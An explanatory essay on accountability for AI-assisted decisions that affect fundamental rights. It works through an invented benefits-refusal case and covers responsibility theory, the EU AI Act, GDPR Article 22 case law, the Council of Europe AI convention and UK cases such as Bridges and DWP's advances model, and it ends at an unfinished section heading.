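# Who must ensure human responsibility when AI systems make decisions affecting fundamental rights

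## Responsibility, accountability and the people behind an AI decision

Public agencies and companies use software to help decide who receives a benefit, a job interview, a loan or a visit from the police. These decisions can affect fundamental rights, the rights that constitutions and human rights treaties guarantee, such as non-discrimination, privacy, social security and a fair hearing. In this field, an AI system is software that scores, ranks, recommends or decides about people, whether it learned from data or follows rules written by people. When such a system contributes to a wrong decision, many people have usually contributed too, from those who passed the law to those who signed the letter announcing the decision. Lawyers, philosophers and governments disagree about which of them should be held accountable and who should ensure that someone is. They also disagree about who must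 secure equal opportunity when a system works tolerably for most applicants but badly for a minority.

### A refused claim

An invented case illustrates the roles. Ilse Marin, a cleaner with two children, applies to her city's benefits agency for help with the rent. She has moved four times in three years because landlords would give her only short leases. The agency's software compares her application with earlier claims and gives it a risk score of 82 out of 100. A high score is supposed to indicate a false claim, and scores above 70 appear on the caseworker's screen with a red label. The caseworker also sees a record of another adult at Marin's address, concludes that she has concealed a partner's income, and refuses the claim. The other adult is actually the previous tenant, whose record a commercial data supplier never closed. Marin receives a two-line letter that mentions neither the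 score nor the record. She falls behind with the rent, appeals, and wins after five months.

| People involved | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | That the agency wanted to score claims by computer, and that they had set it a target for cutting fraud | The law: they could have required reasons in every refusal, or payment during an appeal |
| Managers at the agency | How many flagged claims ended in refusal and how many refusals failed on appeal, though never by ethnic group | The threshold of 70, the eleven minutes allowed for each file, and whether to use scores at all |
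| Staff at the software company | That changes of address weighed heavily in the score, and roughly how often it flagged honest claims | The inputs, the testing, and the manual, which recommended the score only for choosing files to check |
| Staff at the data supplier | That about one address record in thirty was out of date | The records, or a note of their age beside each entry |
| The caseworker | The score, the label and the address record, but not how the software had arrived at the score | The outcome of this one claim, by telephoning Marin |
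| Members of the appeal body | The papers in Marin's file, five months later | The refusal and the arrears, but not the threshold or the software |

Few of the people involved in this case had both the knowledge and the power to act. The supplier's staff knew that some records were out of date but did not know that anyone would use them to refuse rent support. The engineers knew about false alarms, while the agency's managers treated the red label as close to proof. The caseworker was best placed to prevent the wrong decision on this claim, but she had to give written reasons only if she approved a claim against a red label. How much people in her position really decide is a separate empirical question.

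### Three kinds of answerability

Being responsible for a decision means having a duty concerning it and being open to praise or blame for it. The caseworker had a duty to examine the claim fairly. The managers who thought eleven minutes was enough also had a duty, arguably a heavier one.

Accountability is a narrower idea. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever is entitled to an answer. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. They can be as informal as bad publicity, and they can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot enforce a finding, but a parliament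 that reads it can put pressure on the minister.

Under this definition, publishing a technical description of its software does not make the agency accountable. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition because it gives a forum information to work with, but at that point no one has questioned the agency. If a city council committee summons the agency's director, asks why nobody compared refusals across ethnic groups, and can cut the agency's budget, all the elements are present. The director may face several forums at once. Judges will ask whether the refusal was lawful, auditors whether the software was worth its price, and a tenants' association why its members keep losing their homes. Bovens is cautious about groups like the tenants' association, which often cannot impose consequences.

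Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. The agency owes Marin her arrears, and depending on its contracts and on national law, it might recover some of the cost from the software company or the data supplier. Responsibility, accountability and liability can therefore fall on different parties. The managers may deserve most of the blame, the director may have to explain what happened, and the supplier's insurer may pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that writers on computing frequently conflate responsibility with liability, and so overlook everything in responsibility except who compensates whom.

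The case may also involve discrimination, which the law divides into two main categories. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as ethnic origin, sex or disability, and is close to what US law calls disparate treatment. The agency would discriminate directly if its software added points for an applicant's ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, and is close to disparate impact in US law. The points for changing address could be indirect discrimination if migrants in the city move more often than other tenants and the agency cannot show that frequent moves help identify false claims.

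### Many hands

The difficulty of finding the responsible person is older than AI. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) called it the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) explained why neither blaming individuals nor blaming only the organisation works well. If we blame individuals, we may punish people who could not have prevented the outcome, or let a chief "take responsibility" and suffer nothing. Blaming only the organisation treats everyone in it as equally guilty or equally excused.

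Thompson nevertheless thinks we can hold individuals responsible more often than we usually do. In his account, a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission helped cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Marin's caseworker might say that a colleague would also have refused the claim. That is probably true, but Thompson rejects the excuse because if we accept it from one person, we have to accept it from all the others, and then nobody is responsible. The time limit is a better excuse. Thompson thinks it does not clear the caseworker, but that it does require us to say which alternatives she realistically had.

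Bovens lists four ways a forum can deal with many hands: it can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member for the conduct of the whole organisation, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. He finds the proportionate approach the most morally adequate, but courts often prefer to hold the organisation to account because they then do not need to work out who did what. Bovens had public organisations in mind, but Marin's refusal passed through a legislature, an agency and two private companies, and a forum with authority over one of them may have none over the others.

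In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified the problem in computing as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and the industry's practice of owning software while disclaiming liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, found the barriers higher for machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data. Different groups formulate the task, choose the data, train the model and monitor it in use, and they often start from a model that another company trained for general purposes. An error can enter at any stage and grow at the next. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such errors technically challenging but possible.

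Developers can also excuse a system's mistakes as statistical error, which sounds more respectable than blaming a "bug". Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 percent, whose developers can describe every misdiagnosis as one of the mistakes they had predicted. The company that scored Marin could describe its mistake about her in much the same way.

### The responsibility gap

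Some philosophers think that learning systems create a deeper problem than many hands. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that in some cases nobody can fairly be held responsible. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as specified, we hold the operator responsible, and if it does not, the manufacturer. A learning machine changes its own rules while in operation, so neither can predict its behaviour. Matthias gave the example of an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen what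 the lift would learn from the traffic in that building. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, where a system causes harm and no person seems fairly to blame.

The argument assumes that responsibility requires a lot of foresight. Thompson sets a lower standard for negligence in organisations. An executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake, as long as he or she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Nobody at the software company could have predicted a score of 82 for Ilse Marin, but the engineers knew that some honest claimants would be flagged. Matthias conceded in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. On this reasoning, most of the supposed responsibility gap closes for software that scores benefit claims, because its errors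 recur and managers can count them. The gap remains for failures of a kind that no competent person had reason to expect.

Other critics accept that the gap exists but deny that it is a problem. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) discuss the version of this view that Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller proposed in 2016. Simpson and Müller argue that we accept that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone took reasonable precautions, and that we could accept blameless AI failures too, if engineers keep the risk as low as is technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable. But they object that engineers have established standards of care for bridges, while what counts as reasonable care in designing and using AI is still disputed.

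Thompson proposes assigning responsibility in advance. An organisation, or the authority above it, designates particular people as overseers, who must monitor how the organisation works and change it, or recommend changes, when they see a defect. If harm results because they neglected this duty, we know whom to blame, however many other people contributed. The overseers need both independence and detailed knowledge, and Thompson admits that these conflict, since the best knowledge comes from friends inside the organisation. He also notes the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more hands. The agency might appoint an officer who reviews the refusals each month, group by group, and who can suspend the scoring, since without that power the officer would be little more than a scapegoat.

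How much such an appointment achieves depends on what is missing, and here Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are useful, because they divide the gap into four:

- A culpability gap exists when people have legitimate excuses and nobody deserves the blame.
- A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their own decisions to one another, as when the caseworker cannot tell Marin why her score was high.
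- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot obtain an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a contractor keeps the details to itself.
- An active responsibility gap exists when those who design or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

The officer would help most with the first and last of these gaps. Explaining the score to Marin instead requires software that someone at the agency understands and a contract that allows them to talk about it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn more generally against expecting a single legal or technical device to close all four gaps.

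### Why the software cannot answer for itself

A more radical proposal is to hold the machine responsible. The European Parliament came close to this in a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robots. Among other options, such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, it asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The idea had a precedent, since companies are also legal persons. It would have given an injured person a defendant without first having to sort out the roles of designers, owners and users.

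More than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics objected to the proposal in a 2018 open letter, arguing that it overrated what robots could do. Some of them feared that manufacturers would use the new status to escape their own liability. Software owns nothing, so any compensation would have to come from funds that a person or a company had provided. Compulsory insurance can provide those funds without creating a new legal person.

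It makes no sense to blame or sue the software. Cooper and colleagues repeat Nissenbaum's comparison with a bullet, which helps cause a shooting but intends nothing. The analogy with companies is also weaker than it looks. When a court punishes a company, individual members still feel the consequences and individual officials have to respond, as Thompson observes of organisations generally. In October 2020 the Parliament abandoned the idea of treating AI systems as legal persons, reasoning that harm from these systems almost always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

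The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, took a similar position in their 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. Under the recommendation, governments should ensure that ethical and legal responsibility can always be attributed, at any stage of a system's life, to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". People may cede control to a system in limited contexts, but they keep ultimate responsibility. The recommendation does not bind states, and it assigns responsibility to actors according to their roles without ranking them. In Marin's case, it rules out holding the software responsible but does not rule out anyone in the table.

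The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, goes further in sorting these people into roles. The provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer uses it in its own work. In Marin's case, the software company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The Act prohibits some practices and places most of its duties on "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring, parts of policing and the assessment of claims to essential public benefits. Those duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators cited delays in technical standards and in the member states' preparations. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025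 and had published only one harmonised standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date. Systems already in use before the starting dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Marin's agency therefore has until that date if it installed its software in 2025 and leaves the design alone.

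Simple automation may fall outside the Act. Its preamble excludes software that only executes rules defined solely by people, although the 2026 amendment lists expert systems, which reason from explicit rules, among the types of AI that official assessment bodies can examine. Matthias also saw an important difference between expert systems, whose rules people can inspect and correct at any time, and neural networks, where people can only infer what the system has learned by testing how it behaves.

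The difference is smaller for the person affected. Suppose the agency replaced its score with a written rule to refuse anyone who has had four addresses in three years and shares the current one with another registered adult. Marin would still lose her benefit because of the same outdated record. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that responsibility gaps also arise with software that doesn't learn. They cite research by Stavros Zouridis and colleagues on how, when agencies digitise, discretion passes from officials who meet the public to programmers who translate legislation into code. Few people outside the agency see that work. They also cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not disclose why the welfare systems they had built for some US states went wrong. A written rule is easier to correct than a trained model, but someone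 with access to the code has to inspect it first.

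## The case for making governments the final guarantor

Someone needs the power to look for a bad rule or an outdated record before anyone can correct it. Human rights lawyers hold that the state must ensure someone has that power, whoever wrote or uses the software. States are the parties to human rights treaties, and an individual can take a state, but not a software company, to the European Court of Human Rights. In the lawyers' view, officials need not do everything themselves, but the government still owes Ilse Marin a remedy if the agency, its suppliers and their insurers all fail her.

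### What the state owes

International lawyers usually divide a state's duties into respecting, protecting and fulfilling rights. The UN committee that monitors economic and social rights adopted this formula in 1999, and the idea goes back to the American philosopher Henry Shue. A state respects the right to social security if its own agencies do not take benefits away arbitrarily. It protects the right by stopping others from interfering with it, for instance by regulating the company that sells out-of-date address records. It fulfils the right by setting up what people need to enjoy it, such as a benefits scheme and an appeal that takes less than five months.

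Protecting and fulfilling rights are positive obligations, which require the state to act and not merely refrain from doing harm. The European Court of Human Rights applied this principle in *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985). A man had sexually assaulted a sixteen-year-old girl with a mental disability who lived in a private care home. She could not file a criminal complaint herself, and Dutch law did not let her father file one for her, so nobody prosecuted him. Although no official had harmed her, the Court found that the Netherlands had violated her right to private life because its law left her unprotected.

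A government also cannot get rid of these duties by contract. In *Costello-Roberts v. the United Kingdom* (1993), in which a private school headmaster had hit a boy with a gym shoe, the Court held that a state cannot absolve itself of responsibility by delegating its obligations to private bodies. The boy lost by five votes to four because the judges thought the punishment was not severe enough. An agency that buys its risk scores from a company is in much the same position as the state in that case. The Court has also said that positive obligations must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, so even a final guarantor must provide reasonable protection but need not prevent every wrong score.

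The argument also rests on powers that only governments have. Parliament can require every agency to give reasons for a refusal. A regulator with statutory powers can demand the software company's test results, whereas a tenants' association can only ask for them. If the company has gone bankrupt, the treasury can still pay Marin her arrears.

Minorities have particular reason to want such a guarantor. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects half of the qualified applicants with a speech impairment, who make up one percent of all applicants. An employer with two hundred applications for each post will fill it anyway and may never notice the error, and the supplier loses no sales. Elections may not protect people who need rent support either, since most voters will never apply for it and some favour a tough target for cutting fraud. Defenders of the argument therefore want rights that a majority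 cannot easily vote away, and they count judges who can overrule ministers as part of the state.

### Sharing the work with companies

Companies still have work to do when the state is the guarantor. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, divide the work between them. States have a duty to protect people from abuse by businesses through legislation, regulation and courts. Companies have a responsibility to respect rights, so they need to carry out due diligence by finding out whom their activities may harm, acting on what they find, and reporting on it. People who are harmed should have access to a remedy through the courts or through complaint procedures that states and companies provide.

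John Ruggie, the political scientist who drafted the Principles, deliberately chose the weaker word "responsibility" for companies. The Principles are not a treaty, and a company that ignores them does not break international law, although national legislation can make them binding. They are firmer about public contracts, since states keep their human rights obligations when they privatise a service and should supervise the contractor. Marin's city should have included in its contract a right to inspect and explain the score.

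### A treaty on AI

The Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation to which the Strasbourg court belongs, has since set out the state's role in a treaty specifically about AI. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. Article 9 requires states to adopt measures that ensure accountability and responsibility for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 10 requires them to ensure that the use of AI respects equality, and commits them to overcoming inequalities to achieve fair and equal outcomes.

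Article 14, on remedies, is the most useful to someone like Marin. States must ensure that people receive enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or "substantially informed". The last two words matter because a caseworker made the decision about her. However, the article requires remedies only to the extent that a state's other international obligations do, and in keeping with its domestic legal system. States must also assess risks to rights. *When AI governs, who guards our rights?* (United Nations Development Programme, 2026) argues that such assessments fill a gap, because courts and complaints usually address harm only after it has happened.

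The treaty's obligations apply to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, but it is much looser about other private companies. For those, a state must "address" the risks, but it can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures", as long as it declares which it has chosen. A bank that scores loan applicants could face the treaty's full obligations in one country and a voluntary code in another. States may also exempt activities that protect national security. No new court enforces the treaty, and governments instead report to a conference of the parties, which is made up of the member governments.

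Ten parties signed on the first day, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. A signature alone does not oblige a state to carry out the treaty. The Convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

### The police force that did not ask

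National law can be more demanding, as South Wales Police discovered. The public sector equality duty in Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, invoked the duty after the force used facial recognition cameras on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair three months later. The software compared each passing face with those on a watchlist and alerted an officer when it found a close enough match.

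The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020. The force had never tried to establish, itself or through independent testing, whether the software made more mistakes about women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data, calling it a trade secret. The judges found this understandable but said it did not excuse the police, who could not delegate their duty. An officer looked at each match before anyone intervened, but the judges did not consider this sufficient, because people make mistakes too. They had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the force broke the law by failing to find out whether it was. The force also lost because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and because its data protection assessment was deficient.

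The judgment shows that the equality duty obliges a public body to inquire into possible disparities, but a body that finds one need only take it properly into account. Police use of the technology continued to grow. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. In 2023 its scientists found that the live system showed no statistically significant ethnic disparity at a strict matching threshold, but produced more false matches for Black people at looser ones. In December 2025 the Home Office disclosed that a different system, which searches stored police photographs, had wrongly returned Black and Asian people more often at some settings. That month it opened a consultation on a specific legal framework for facial recognition, more than five years after the judges had found the existing rules too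 vague.

### What governments have done so far

Britain is unusual in having such a duty and a court ruling that applies it to software. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) scored 135 countries out of 100. Researchers in each country collected evidence for the period from November 2023 to September 2025, and a separate team checked it. The index uses 38 indicators based on human rights law and UNESCO's recommendation, according to *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026). Government policy makes up 60 percent of a score, civil society 10 percent, and background conditions such as the rule of law the remaining 30 percent. Governments lose points for using AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring or discriminatory public services.

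The average score was about 35. Commitments were nearly universal, and the means of enforcing them were rare:

| Evidence the researchers found | Countries, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Some form of commitment to responsible AI | 128 |
| Training courses or workshops to implement a policy | 70 |
| An independent oversight body | 28 |
| A system for monitoring and evaluation | 22 |
| Rules requiring disclosure of the government's own algorithms | about 24 (18 percent) |
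| Credible reports of unacceptable-risk use by the government itself | 35 |

The researchers found evidence of implementation in 55 percent of cases where a country had a policy on one of the index's topics. In developing countries, the figure was 45 percent. Both figures are generous, since even a workshop counts as evidence of implementation. Rules on transparency in general were the most common, but disclosure of the government's own systems was the weakest of all the policy indicators. This suggests that governments are more willing to require openness from companies than to practise it themselves.

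The index shows some real advances on redress. A 2025 law in Kyrgyzstan lets people object to an automated decision and appeal to a regulator or a court, and Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law lets them ask for human intervention. But the indicator covers rules and government initiatives, not how many people used them or won. Adams and colleagues also credit European Union members with binding law on redress, partly because of the AI Act, which accounts for 51 of the 76 gains in enforceable protection since the first edition. Some of that protection does not yet apply because the Act's high-risk duties have been postponed.

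Average scores were 55 in developed economies and 27 in developing ones, where 78 percent of the policies were not binding. Vilas Dhar, who heads a philanthropic foundation and wrote one of the index's forewords, blames a lack of bargaining power more than of skill, because these governments must regulate technology that they depend on and cannot replace. This weakens one premise of the case for the state, that governments can compel suppliers, because a government can do so only if it can manage without the supplier.

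### When the government is the user

Governments themselves caused many of the worst cases, including Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In Serbia, according to UNDP, an automated system uses 130 data points to determine who qualifies for welfare, and thousands have lost benefits, with Roma among those hit hardest. The 35 governments in the last row of the table include those of Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. Adams and colleagues caution that open countries may look worse because their misuse is easier to document, but that hardly shows that other countries have less misuse. If governments are to guarantee rights against AI systems, it seems that they must often protect people from the state's own use of those systems.

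The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is a current example. It serves about 23 million people, and in November 2026 it was testing an AI model to choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, its staff should review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026). The department said staff would make all the decisions, but researchers warned that the selection could disadvantage some claimants.

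In October the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and she gave no rates. The reply may be accurate, since a review is not formally a fraud investigation, though that distinction may not reassure claimants whose payments are under review. Spencer, however, had not limited his question to fraud or to direct referrals.

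There is better evidence on an older model, which scores new claimants' requests for advances, or early payments. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department's own analysis for 2024–25, found the model about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraudulent requests. It also found that the model flagged people aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, and that these flags were only 0.58 times as likely to prove correct. The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Staff rejected flagged requests from both nationality groups at almost the same rate, so the flags were about as accurate for non-UK nationals, but a larger share of non-UK applicants were checked and found to have done nothing wrong.

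The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had minimal concerns about discrimination and kept using the model while planning to retrain it. In its defence, the median delay for people whom staff cleared was one day. But age was the only protected characteristic it measured, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. It treated nationality as unprotected, although the Equality Act includes nationality in its definition of race. After the Bridges judgment, it is hard to see how a department can satisfy itself that a model does not discriminate by race or sex without measuring either. The model's direct savings were also modest. In a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, DWP put them at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests, and credited its wider controls with preventing far more fraud.

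### Whether one part of the state can check another

Defenders of the state's role reply that the state comprises separate bodies, some of which can hold others to account. Ministers run the department, but Parliament can question them, auditors can examine the accounts and judges can declare a practice unlawful. In Bovens's terms, the department is the actor and the other public bodies are its forums. Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2025) records that when an MP asked in July 2025 whether anyone independent oversaw the department's algorithms, the department named the data protection regulator, the National Audit Office and Parliament.

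The pressure has had some effect. In February 2024 an internal analysis of the advances model found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but it became public only after a freedom of information request, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Accounts Committee later concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. The department then promised to publish its bias analyses, as Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports. Without the committee, the figures for older and foreign claimants might well have stayed internal too.

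Inspection behind closed doors has been less convincing. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which has protected the rights of EU citizens living in Britain since Brexit, visited the department to examine the advances model. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA said it was satisfied that nationality was not among the model's risk factors and that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. The department's own figures show that a model can flag foreigners more often even when nationality is left out. The IMA may have had good grounds for its conclusion. Perhaps EU citizens differ from other foreign nationals, or a day's delay is too slight to count. But outsiders cannot check, because the details are classified and the IMA could not publish them.

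Individual complaints do not make up for this. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose claim the department reviewed repeatedly, although her doctor had warned that she was a suicide risk. No AI is known to have selected her for review, but her case shows how selection can harm someone even when a person makes every decision. The Independent Case Examiner, who handles complaints that the department has failed to resolve, upheld two of hers, with payments of £250 and £100. The second decision came after another review had begun.

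A court can do more, but only if someone brings a case. Bridges knew the police had scanned his face in the shopping street because he had read "Automatic Facial Recognition" on the side of their van. People who request an advance from DWP get no such notice, and the employee who makes the decision is not told that a model picked the case. DWP withholds the model's design under an exemption in the freedom of information law and offers only the ordinary appeal against a refusal.

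## The case for holding the organisation that uses the system responsible

The DWP could switch off its advances model at any time, whatever Parliament, auditors or judges do. This power is central to the case for holding deployers responsible. A deployer chooses the system, decides what to use it for and how much weight to give its output, and deals with the person affected. In Ilse Marin's case, the agency, not the software company, set the score threshold and the time limit for each file and sent the refusal letter.

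The argument also relies on how the law treats delegation to people. Most legal systems hold employers responsible for what their staff do at work, so an agency cannot tell a claimant to sue a careless caseworker instead. An agency that gives the same task to software has delegated it just as voluntarily. If the law excused the agency in that case, the agency could reduce its liability by replacing staff with software, and claimants would lose protection for a reason that has nothing to do with them. Holding the agency responsible also lets Marin claim against it without working out which of the many parties involved caused the mistake.

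### What Article 22 prohibits

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied a version of this reasoning since 2018. Its duties fall mainly on the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how personal data is processed, normally the deployer. Article 22 protects people from decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a refusal of rent support, if these decisions rest "solely" on automated processing.

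The regulation does not define "decision". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the leading case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the word broadly enough to include a calculated credit score. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if the person affected never objects.

The word "solely" is harder to interpret. The regulation's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention, but neither shows how much a person must do before Article 22 no longer applies. In guidelines they revised in 2018, European data protection authorities wrote that a token check is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

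Marin's agency would point out that a caseworker opened the file, saw the address record and refused the claim. Marin's lawyer would reply that the caseworker had eleven minutes and had to give written reasons only if she disagreed with the red label. The lawyer might add that reviewers in experiments have sometimes followed wrong scores. The agency's managers have the best evidence of whether caseworkers follow the label, because they know how many flagged claims were refused.

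Article 22 allows fully automated decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. A bank might rely on the contract, but a benefits agency needs a law, because consent means little when the applicant needs the benefit to pay the rent. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health.

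Even when an exception applies, a controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. The CJEU held that these must include the same three rights, as well as measures to correct inaccurate data, minimise errors and prevent discrimination. The legislators in Marin's case would therefore share responsibility with the agency if they had authorised automatic refusals without such safeguards.

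### Pending changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, but the article has not changed so far. The proposal is part of a wider "Digital Omnibus" and is separate from the amendment that postponed parts of the AI Act. The Commission wanted to turn the article into a list of permitted automated decisions and let companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

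The proposal met resistance in the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate legislation. The Council's first compromise draft appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In June, the Council's *Guidance for further work* (2026) did not list Article 22 among the disputes still open, but it recorded that many governments had objected to the lack of an impact assessment, particularly for changes to the GDPR that could affect fundamental rights.

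EU governments settled their position on the Digital Omnibus in October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the institutions can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Britain, which kept the GDPR after Brexit, has already relaxed its version. Legislation from 2025 allows fully automated decisions on most legal grounds, as long as the organisation provides safeguards, and keeps tighter limits for sensitive data.

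### When the score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

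The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays a determining role in whether a bank grants a loan. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the CJEU did not accept that SCHUFA was only preparing other people's decisions. Otherwise, a gap in the law would leave OQ without an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had made no decision, and the bank could not provide one because lenders generally do not have the information.

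The ruling moves responsibility from the organisation that deals with the applicant to the one that calculates the score. SCHUFA's scoring is now unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and the German court doubted that national legislation provided one, since that legislation regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. The lender may still be responsible too. Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty falls on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender".

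Oddly, SCHUFA's duties therefore depend on its customers' behaviour. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, noted that it was not obvious a score could count as a decision, and that the judges relied on the finding that lenders draw strongly on it. If banks began to give real weight to payslips and interviews, the same score might no longer be a decision, even though SCHUFA had changed nothing.

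The ruling would probably not help Marin against the software company. SCHUFA calculates its scores itself, whereas Marin's agency produces the score using software it has bought. She could still use the ruling against the agency. If caseworkers refuse nearly every claim with a red label, she can argue that the score was the real decision and the caseworker's review a formality. But a court might hesitate because the CJEU case involved separate organisations, while the agency produced both Marin's score and the refusal.

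### What explanation the person is owed

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. Vienna's city council, which was supposed to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing more.

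CK sued again, and an expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores produced by the same method. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of its result, but that neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step provides one. The controller must explain, briefly and in plain language, how it actually used the person's data, even if the calculation is complex. For a credit profile, the judges suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

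A controller that wants to protect a trade secret must still hand the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

If Article 22 applied to Marin's refusal, the agency might have to tell her that her score would have been below 70 with one change of address instead of four. She could then argue that short leases are not a sign of fraud. But the explanation might not reveal the mistake about the previous tenant, because that record appeared beside the score. To find it, she would need to use her ordinary right of access to her personal data. That right applies whether or not a person made the decision, and the CJEU distinguished it from the right to an explanation.

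People must be persistent to enforce either right. More than five years passed between CK's victory in Austria and the EU Court of Justice's ruling, and few people would fight that long over €10 a month.

### The deployer's duties under the AI Act

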